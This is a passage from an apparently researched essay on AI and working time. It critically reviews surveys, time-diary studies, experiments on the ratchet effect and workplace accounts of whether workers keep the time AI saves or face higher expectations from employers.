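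The correlation between the time people saved and how much more they produced was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suh and Oh infer that workers did not turn the saved time into extra output.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose AI cuts the time a report takes by a fifth. One worker writes the same number of reports in eight hours instead of ten, so she records two hours saved and unchanged output. Her colleague keeps writing for ten hours and produces a quarter more reports, so he records higher output but no time saved, even though AI sped up his work just as much. One would expect a correlation near zero from a mixture of such workers, and it doesn't show how many there are of each.

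Some of the answers about output are also hard to believe. About 36% of users reported that their output had fallen, and two fifths of them said this was because they weren't yet used to AI. If many people misjudged their output or misread the question, their errors would push the measured correlation towards zero.

### How much of the saved time became leisure

On-the-job leisure is time at work that a person doesn't spend working, such as a longer coffee break or ten minutes on her phone. Suh and Oh measured it as the gap between total and actual working hours. They found that AI had raised on-the-job leisure as a share of users' time at work by 1.3 percentage points, or about 31 minutes in a 40-hour week.

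If the 36-hour worker above had spent all 82 minutes on leisure, the share would have risen by 3.4 points. So users seem to have spent only about two fifths of the time they saved on leisure, and to have either left work earlier or done something else with the rest.

But the 1.3 points may describe all workers, not just users. Suh and Oh also write that users in professional occupations saved the most, at 2.8%. That is below the 3.8% average for users, so it makes sense only if it includes professionals who didn't use AI. If the leisure figure also includes non-users, it is almost exactly what workers would have gained by taking the whole 1.4% saving as leisure. The share of saved time that went to leisure could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

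Workers who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs. On a scale from −5 to 5, satisfaction rose by 0.039 for each 1% of time saved, but by only 0.007 for each 1% of extra output. Someone with the average saving of 3.8% was only 0.15 points more satisfied. People who like AI may also exaggerate how much time it saves and how much it improves their job.

Suh and Oh attribute their results to the way many employers assign work. Someone who must deliver ten reports a month gains little from delivering eleven, and can relax once the tenth is finished.

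### What Danish users did with the time

In Humlum and Vestergaard's late-2024 survey of 11 occupations exposed to AI, 85% of chatbot users said they had used saved time for other tasks. About 30% had spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% had taken more breaks or leisure. Respondents could give several answers. The percentages are shares of people rather than of time, so someone who did one small extra task and spent the rest of the saved time on a break would still be among the 85%.

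Chatbots created some of the extra work. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users had new workloads because of them. Where employers did promote them, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new kinds of task. Checking the quality of AI output and making sure people used AI within the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting chatbots into existing work made up another 26%. Time spent on tasks such as correcting an AI draft reduces the time saved.

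Chatbots also created work for some people who saved no time by using them. About 4% of non-users had new workloads because of chatbots, as did 10% of teachers who had never used one. Most of these teachers were monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI, which has probably made their working week longer or more crowded.

The Danish survey may understate leisure. Statistics Denmark sent the invitations, and some people may not want to tell a government agency that they use a chatbot to take longer breaks. Korean respondents didn't have to admit to taking more leisure, because Suh and Oh calculated it by subtracting one number of hours from another.

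### Longer hours in American diaries

Jiang and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey, in which a government interviewer asks each respondent about the previous day and records their activities in 15-minute steps. Their sample covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and leaves out the technology sector. Such diaries are usually more reliable than people's estimates of how many hours they work, because it is easier to remember yesterday than to add up a typical week.

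The researchers did not know who used AI, so they had an OpenAI model score how closely about 9,000 influential AI patents matched the tasks of each occupation. They then ranked occupations from 1 to 100 by their total score over the previous five years. Management analysts rank near the top, and barbers and dancers near the bottom.

| Comparison of an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th | Weekly work | Weekly leisure |
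|---|---|---|
| All years, 2004–2023 | +2.25 hours | −1.55 hours |
| All years, within the same occupation as its exposure changes | +1.15 hours | also lower |
| Change from 2022 to 2023, using exposure to generative AI | +3.75 hours | −3.85 hours |

The second row is more convincing than the first, because management analysts may always have worked longer than barbers for reasons unrelated to AI. The lost leisure was mostly time spent relaxing, socialising or travelling, while screen time hardly changed.

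ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so 19 of the 20 years of diaries predate it. The patents behind the ranking include Microsoft's automatic text completion from 2002, Apple's touchscreen gestures from 2013 and a video doorbell from 2015. The long-run results may show how two decades of software and smartphones changed office work, but they provide little evidence about chatbots.

Only the comparison of 2022 with 2023 concerns generative AI, and its result, an average difference of 3.75 hours a week, is too large to be credible. By the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. It is therefore generous to assume that in 2023 the share of users was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. Even then, if only users worked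 longer, each would have had to add 12.5 hours a week to produce that difference.

The estimate is also imprecise. It rests on 8,148 people who each described one day, and many of them described a day off. The 95% range, recalculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours. Other changes to desk jobs in 2023, such as employers calling staff back to the office, could also have contributed to the result. Jiang and colleagues allowed for changes common to a whole state or industry, but not for changes specific to desk jobs within an industry.

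### Why AI might lengthen the working day

Jiang and colleagues propose three reasons for the longer hours, one of which is higher productivity. If AI lets a consultant do more in an hour, each extra hour earns her or her employer more, so both have a reason to add hours. The economist William Stanley Jevons similarly predicted in 1865 that more efficient engines would increase demand for coal. The diaries fit this explanation, because hours rose most where AI complements people's work rather than replacing it. The difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 2.8 hours a week, and hourly wages were higher too.

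AI can also lengthen hours by making it easier for employers to monitor staff, which gives staff a reason to put in more time. After the pandemic sent people home in 2020, those in jobs more open to AI surveillance went on to work 2.2 hours a week longer than those in less open jobs. There was no such pattern among self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them. The comparison with self-employed people is a clever check, but the evidence concerns software that employers use on their staff, not assistants that workers choose to use.

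The study's remaining explanation is that workers have little bargaining power. Someone who can easily find another job can insist on taking part of a productivity gain as time off. Where vacancies were plentiful relative to jobs, the increase in weekly hours was 2.9 hours smaller. That difference is about as large as the average increase, so workers there may not have worked longer at all. Where few employers dominated local hiring, hours rose more.

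Companies whose staff became more exposed to AI also became more profitable, which fits the view that workers got little of the gain. But moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure lowered staff's job ratings on the employer-review site Glassdoor only slightly, by 0.026 points out of 5.

### How the three results fit together

For example, a salaried worker might be at the office for 40 hours a week and actively work for 36 of them. An assistant saves her 1.5 hours on her weekly reports. The next table shows what different kinds of data would record, depending on how she uses that time.

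| What she does | Paid hours | Hours of work in a diary | Hours of active work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes more breaks at her desk | 40 | 40 | 34.5 |
| Does other tasks | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Leaves early on Friday | 40 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Does other tasks and stays two hours late | 40 | 42 | 38 |

We can't distinguish these four cases using payroll records if her employer reports her contracted hours. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out a change of more than 2% in recorded hours, so Danish users did not take their whole 2.8% time saving as shorter paid hours. But they could have worked more or less intensely without anyone recording it.

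Time diaries would show whether a worker left early or stayed late. They would probably miss extra breaks, since few people mention ten minutes on their phone when an interviewer asks about their morning at work. Jiang and colleagues exclude any socialising and relaxing at work that respondents do report, and get similar results when they include it. So Korean workers could be having an easier time at work while Americans stay at work longer.

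Whether workers keep the time they save may depend less on the country than on whether their managers can see the saving. Many of the Danish employers encouraged chatbots, so their managers would expect staff to get through work faster. Workers who save time in secret can keep it. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who hid their use of AI from managers, and consultants who were open with their peers but concealed from clients paying a fixed price how much time they had saved. They may be less willing to report slack in a survey, so self-reports could miss the savings that workers keep.

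The differences between countries are harder to judge because the Korean survey covers every occupation, including many with fixed duties, while the Danish one covers only jobs where chatbots are most useful. Nobody has asked workers in both countries the same questions.

### What newer data add

AI saved American workers 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in spring 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series built from a national survey. Most of the increase came from new users. Dividing each figure by the share of workers who had used AI in the past week gives a saving per user of about 5% in late 2024 and 5.5% in spring 2026. Respondents estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, so the series doesn't show what they did with the time they saved.

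Surveys differ widely on how much time AI saves. In a 2025 survey of eight countries by Indeed's Hiring Lab, summarised by HR Dive, more than 8 in 10 workers who used AI reported saving at least an hour a day. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), only 15% of recent users reported saving more than four hours that week, and the median user saved one to two hours. Indeed's respondents most often put the time into other tasks, as the Danes did. By contrast, 70% of workers in a survey for the video-call company Zoom, reported by Fortune (2026), felt that AI was helping them step away from their screens. Zoom sells AI tools on that promise, so its survey deserves less weight.

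Software that records activity on work computers may measure time better than asking people, but it doesn't show why their work changed. The monitoring company ActivTrak compared 10,584 users at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Fortune reported in March 2026 that employees who used AI were spending twice as long on email and less time on focused work. In November, Moore (2026) reported in *The goal can't simply be AI usage* that AI users were working up to 90 minutes more a day, which is a maximum, not an average. People may start using AI because they have just been given a bigger project, in which case a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the extra work to AI.

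A randomised trial avoids that problem. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned half of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms to get an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. Over six months, workers with the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the tasks people did. This is the best evidence that an assistant can save workers time that they keep, though several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the tool.

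The trial can't show what happens when everyone in an office has the tool, including how employers might respond. Half of the participants didn't get it, so a manager could hardly raise the whole team's workload to match what the half who had it could do. Most changes also came in things people could do alone, such as reading email, rather than in things they had to arrange with colleagues.

Diaries from 2024 onwards would be the best test of whether working days have grown longer, because they cover a period when tens of millions of people were using AI at work. The American survey runs every year, so researchers could repeat the comparison with these diaries, but no one appears to have published such a study. To say who keeps the time saved, researchers would also need to ask diary respondents whether they use AI and record breaks at work more carefully.

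### What slack at work is worth

If a worker finishes sooner and relaxes, her output, pay and paid hours all stay the same, and so does official productivity, which is output divided by hours. She is still better off. In the worked example near the beginning, she is the worker whose target stays the same, and her employer gets none of the gain.

The Korean estimate of 31 minutes a week adds up to about 27 hours of extra slack a year. For someone earning $30 an hour, that time is worth about $800 at her full wage. If she values slack at her desk at only a quarter of her wage, it is worth about $200 a year, which is still more than the $54 to $126 raise that the Danish pass-through estimates imply for a similar salary. Some workers may therefore benefit more from the extra time than from higher pay. The Stanford total probably already includes part of this value.

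Few workers save much time, though. In Korea, about half of recent users saved a noticeable amount, and they make up fewer than one in five workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a non-random online sample of 20,275 American workers in summer 2026. A third used AI regularly and saved at least an hour a week, so the typical worker saved less than that or nothing. Half of all the hours saved went to 8% of workers.

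Workers who save time tend to be better off already. In the same survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those whose education ended with high school. Workers may not keep the time they save, since 66% of workers in places where almost everyone uses AI reported that their employer now expects more work from them.

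## Workplace studies and interviews: how more comes to be expected

Economists have a theory of how employers come to expect more, and they have tested it in experiments. Two Berkeley researchers also spent eight months watching expectations rise inside one company. Surveys can't show how this happens, but they suggest that it is happening in many computer-based jobs and much less often elsewhere.

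### The ratchet effect

Suppose a worker writes 10 reports in a 40-hour week and earns $1,200. With an AI assistant she can write 13 in the same time. Her manager notices and makes 13 her new target, but her pay and hours stay the same.

| | Reports a week | Hours needed | Spare hours | Pay per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 40 | 0 | $120 |
| With AI, old target | 10 | 30.8 | 9.2 | $120 |
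| With AI, new target | 13 | 40 | 0 | $92 |

Under the new target, she loses 9.2 spare hours a week and her employer gets three extra reports, which would have cost $360 at the old rate. She is no worse off than before she had the assistant, as long as 40 hours of checking AI drafts is no more tiring than 40 hours of writing.

If she expects this, she has a reason to keep writing 10. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) uses the term "ratchet effect" for this response, in which workers hold back because they expect high output to bring a higher quota or a lower rate of pay. In the theory, a worker knows better than her manager how much she can do, and the manager can't make a binding promise to leave the target alone.

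Suppose the employer pays her $120 for each report instead of a salary. In the first week she writes 13 and earns $360 extra. The employer then cuts the rate to $92, so that 13 reports bring in about $1,200 again. If she values a spare hour at $10, she loses free time worth about $92 a week by writing 13 reports instead of 10. After four weeks that loss exceeds the $360, and she would have been better off hiding how many reports she could write.

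In an experiment at Texas Tech University, Cardella and Depew paid participants by the piece for a simple task over two periods. One group had a fixed rate throughout, which showed how much people could produce. Others knew that producing too much in the first period would lower their own rate in the second, and they produced significantly less. When the cut depended on the output of a whole group, people hardly held back, because each could hope that the others would do so instead. They held back again when group members could talk beforehand.

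The group result probably describes many offices better than the individual result. A person who slows down alone barely changes her team's total, so she has little reason to do it. The manager then sees what the team can do with AI and can raise the target for everyone.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. Cardella and Depew cite a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less in a trial period when low output could earn them a better rate. They also cite a study of farm tenancy contracts that found little sign of the effect.

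### When workers keep some of the gain

Competition between employers can stop the ratchet. In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found that participants held back substantially without competition and hardly at all with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, make a similar argument about managers of state-owned firms. They argue that a government can't credibly promise to leave targets alone when it is the only employer, but can once managers are able to leave for private firms.

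In the example, if a rival offers $1,300 a week for 13 reports, the worker's employer has to give her $100 of its $360 gain or lose her. But a rival has little reason to make that offer if other people can write just as many reports with a free assistant. That may be why Danish chatbot users got no visible raise.

A manager also can't raise a target because of a gain she doesn't know about. Many public employees in the EU may have had gains their managers didn't know about in March 2025, when Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries. In the EU, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Hiding a gain has a drawback, though. Cardella and Depew found that holding back lowered people's later productivity, probably because they had practised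 less.

Workers also gain if employers keep their promises about piece rates. At a steady rate of $120, the report writer would earn $1,560 a week. In the past, many employers cut the rate once workers earned too much. Even a firm that has promised not to cut rates can move people to a new job with a new rate, or hire new workers at a lower one.

### Freelancers and housewives

Freelancers have no manager to raise their targets. In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, Harford (2026) imagines a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can now do ten hours' work in two. If that work earns $600, her hourly earnings rise from $60 to $300. She can afford to work less because she is effectively richer (the income effect). But going home after two hours of a ten-hour day now means giving up $2,400, which gives her a reason to keep working (the substitution effect). Economic theory doesn't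 predict which she will choose.

Her choice also depends on how long the price lasts. Harford compares programmers to alchemists who have learned to turn lead into gold and should sell as much as they can before everyone copies the method. If rivals push the price of the two-hour job down to $120, she has to do five of them, and work ten hours, to earn $600 again. Her customers then get five times as much for their money, while she works the same hours for the same pay as at the start, even though nobody ordered her to do more.

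Household appliances are a precedent. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that appliances took much of the drudgery out of American housework but saved housewives little time. A washing machine made each load easier, but families washed their clothes more often and stopped paying laundresses or commercial laundries to do it. Joann Vanek found in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) that full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s.

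Later estimates show that women did save some time. Valerie Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, found that women of prime working age spent about six fewer hours a week on housework in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Families benefited from cleaner clothes, but it took decades for the women who washed them to save much of that time.

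Harford gives office examples of the same pattern. PowerPoint led highly paid professionals to make their own slides, badly, and email filled evenings and weekends with messages of little value. Paid working hours did eventually fall, though, from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today, according to a calculation by the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*. This took 150 years, and unions and laws limiting the working week contributed.

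### Eight months in a technology company

The fullest account of rising expectations is Ranganathan and Ye's 2026 Harvard Business Review article, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. They studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025. They observed staff in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

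Ranganathan and Ye found that people took on tasks that others used to do. Product managers and designers started writing code, and researchers did engineering work. Some of these tasks might once have justified hiring someone. Engineers then spent more time checking and correcting their colleagues' AI-assisted code, often in quick chats at someone's desk. If an engineer spends three hours fixing a designer's feature that he could have written in four, her work has saved him only one hour.

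Work also spread into more of the day. People sent prompts at lunch, during meetings and just before leaving their desks, so that the AI could work while they were away. Typing one line felt more like chatting than working, which made it easy to do in the evening too. Some realised only later that their breaks no longer left them rested.

Staff also did more things at once. They ran several AI agents in parallel, returned to tasks they had long put off, and wrote code by hand while an assistant produced another version. Working this way gave them a sense of momentum, but they had to keep switching attention and checking results. Willison (2026), *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a software developer's blog post about the article, describes a similar experience. Willison often has two or three projects running in parallel and feels almost drained after an hour or two.

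Expectations rose even without explicit demands. When people saw colleagues finishing more, that speed came to seem normal. They then relied more on AI to keep up, which let them attempt more and raised the norm again. The company resembles the groups in Cardella and Depew's experiment that could not talk beforehand, since nobody gained by holding back alone. The motives differed, though, because many of these workers found the extra work rewarding in itself.

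A worker who does more because she enjoys it may be better off. But she can misjudge how tired she will be, and she makes a colleague who keeps to the old pace look slow. That colleague may then use AI mainly to keep up, like the parents who would pay more for an AI subscription when other teenagers had one.

The study covers a single company in an industry that adopted AI early, and the researchers describe it as still in progress. They had no comparison company without AI, so they can't rule out that a growing or nervous firm would have worked its staff harder anyway. The article doesn't report pay, so some of the gain may have gone to staff as raises or bonuses. AI use was voluntary, which shows that pressure can build without a mandate. It may also mean that the findings draw heavily on the most enthusiastic people, who are the most likely to overextend themselves.

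Interviews and written comments from other software workers include similar complaints. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) reported bosses "giving me more work to do in less time", and another had taken over data science work after layoffs. But other participants said AI had made their work easier. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an engineer was accountable for AI output and so had to check it line by line. The engineer described the pressure as coming from within: "now you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more".

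### What Claude users said about who benefits

A much larger set of interviews looks more favourable to workers. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), an automated interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users in December 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI, and Claude classified their answers.

About a quarter of the people interviewed indicated who was gaining from their higher productivity. Most of them named themselves, citing faster work, a wider range of tasks or free time. Another 10% of this group, only about 2,000 people or 2.5% of everyone interviewed, said that employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it.

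The interviewer did not ask directly about higher demands, so the 2.5% counts only users who happened to mention them and is not an estimate of how many face them. One developer complained that project managers had started "giving harder and harder tickets and bugs to solve".

Among early-career workers, 60% indicated that they benefited personally, compared with 80% of senior professionals. The gap could mean that junior staff have less power to keep what they gain. But Claude inferred career stage from passing remarks, and many people counted as senior had mentioned running their own businesses. Owners have no employer to take the gain, so they would raise the senior figure even if junior and senior employees fared equally well.

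The interviews also covered only people with personal Claude accounts who chose to take part. Anthropic acknowledges that users with company accounts may be more likely to say that the value goes to their employers. The 10% figure is therefore probably too low for workers in general.

In April 2026 Anthropic started a monthly survey with more structured questions. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives the first results, from about 9,700 users whose answers the company could link to their use of Claude. Of these, 86% reported working faster and 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. The published results cover expected pay but not whether employers had raised their demands or who had received the gains so far. When asked what they hoped for in ten years, about a third wanted the gains widely shared, and just over half wanted AI to take over tedious work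 and leave them more free time.

### Employers who demand more and employers who share

Some employers have set explicit expectations. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo that made using AI well a basic requirement for all staff. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI couldn't do the work, and the company planned to add questions about AI use to performance reviews. Lütke wrote that in a company growing by 20% to 40% a year, people had to improve at least that fast to keep qualifying for their jobs. At 30% a year, the report writer's target would rise from 10 to 13 after one year and to about 22 after three.

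Staff at the company the Berkeley researchers studied informally absorbed work that might have justified another job, and Lütke's rule on hiring makes that practice a policy. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Fortune that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, and that he could now get 20 hours of work done. Lichtenberg also quotes a Google Cloud executive who said companies were quietly keeping the efficiency gains.

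Mandates as detailed as Shopify's are probably uncommon. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a random sample of US employees, 26% said in August 2026 that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. In organisations that had adopted AI, 36% of employees strongly agreed that their manager supported their team's use of it. Most employers have not explained how they want staff to use AI, so any rise in expectations is more likely to come through ordinary workloads and comparison with colleagues.

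An employer could also agree to share the gain. If the report writer worked a four-day week of 32 hours at full pay, she could write 10.4 reports with AI, slightly more than she used to write in five days. She would get an extra day off and her employer would be no worse off than before. Tabarrok makes the same point about the whole economy. If AI cut the work to be done by 40%, the result could be 40% unemployment or a three-day week for everyone. He proposes that governments declare an "AI dividend" and create more public holidays.

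Some employers have shortened the working week without AI. In a British trial in the second half of 2022, 61 organisations cut hours for about 2,900 workers without cutting pay, and 56 of them chose to continue with the shorter hours, according to Autonomy's *The results are in* (2023). The trial shows that a shorter week can work for willing employers, but because the organisations had volunteered, it doesn't show that most employers would offer one.

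Even a generous agreement would change little for the average user so far. Danish workers reported saving 2.8% of their hours, or about an hour a week. An employer who gave all of that time back could let everyone leave an hour early on Fridays, but a four-day week would need a saving of about 20%.

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies adopt an "AI practice", with pauses before major decisions, notifications held until natural breaks, and protected time with colleagues. These measures could prevent exhaustion, but the employer would still get the extra output. Harford focuses instead on job design, citing the economist Claudia Goldin. She contrasts "greedy jobs" in law and banking, which reward people for always being available, with pharmacy, where staff can hand over to an equally qualified colleague at the end of a shift. Harford suggests that AI agents could help with such handovers,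 so that people could stop work on time even when there is more to do.

### How widespread higher expectations are

Studies have found that employers expect more of workers in many workplaces, but they don't show that this is general. Esnaashari and colleagues make the broadest comparison. Across all their regions, about 80% of public-sector users thought generative AI had made them more productive, and 29% said it had increased what was expected of them. Without the South African users, the 29% figure would be below 20%.

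Polls of office workers find higher shares. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) describes a poll of 1,068 Americans for Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software. Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026) covers a British survey by Owl Labs, which sells video-conferencing equipment. The two surveys worded the question differently.

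| Source | Respondents | Date | Said more was expected because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esnaashari and colleagues | Public-sector users in the UK, EU and US | March 2025 | Under 20% in each |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | Public-sector users in South Africa | March 2025 | More than half |
| EconoTimes | US users in computer-based jobs | October 2026 | 46% |
| Business Quarter | UK employees | Reported September 2026 | 57% |

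The kind of work probably explains part of the difference. Even in the public sector, nearly half of users in technology and digital services said AI had raised expectations, compared with around 20% in other professions. The South African sample was younger and had more technology staff and supervisors than the others. About half of the South African respondents said their organisation had adopted AI, the highest share of any region, so their managers were more likely to know about the gains.

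The later surveys may also show higher figures because AI improved and spread between March 2025 and autumn 2026. No survey has put the same question to the same kind of workers at both dates, so the increase could equally come from differences in who answered. The vendors' samples also deserve some suspicion, because companies that sell tracking software or meeting cameras benefit from stories about overstretched offices.

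*AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 knowledge workers by the headset maker Jabra. In the survey, 85% said they were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, and only 35% said any part of their work had shrunk. Jabra attributes the growth to AI, but respondents were describing all the changes in their work over the year, including any caused by promotions or unfilled vacancies.

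Lazer and colleagues found that 45% of American workers use AI for work at least once a month. If 20% to 46% of them face higher expectations because of it, that is roughly 9% to 21% of all American workers. The upper end is probably too high because it applies the rate for computer-based jobs to everyone who uses AI. But neither end includes non-users whose workload has grown because other people use AI, such as the Danish teachers who now have to deal with their pupils' use of chatbots.

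Higher expectations don't necessarily use up all the time AI saves. Two thirds of the public-sector users said generative AI freed time for more creative or enjoyable work, so some must have kept part of the time saved even though more was expected of them. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a study of software developers, 68.6% of frequent AI users gave a positive rating to how manageable their workload was, although some described pressure to deliver more and faster. *From Gains to Strains* (2025), another study of developers, links burnout to managers who expect ever more output while staff spend extra time checking and debugging what AI produces.

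Gallup's latest results give little sign of widespread overload. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing than before they started using it, and that most reported no change in mental effort or collaboration. These results are compatible with the Berkeley account, because a sizeable minority can struggle while most workers are unaffected. But they suggest that the Berkeley company, where people in almost every role took on more, is an extreme case.
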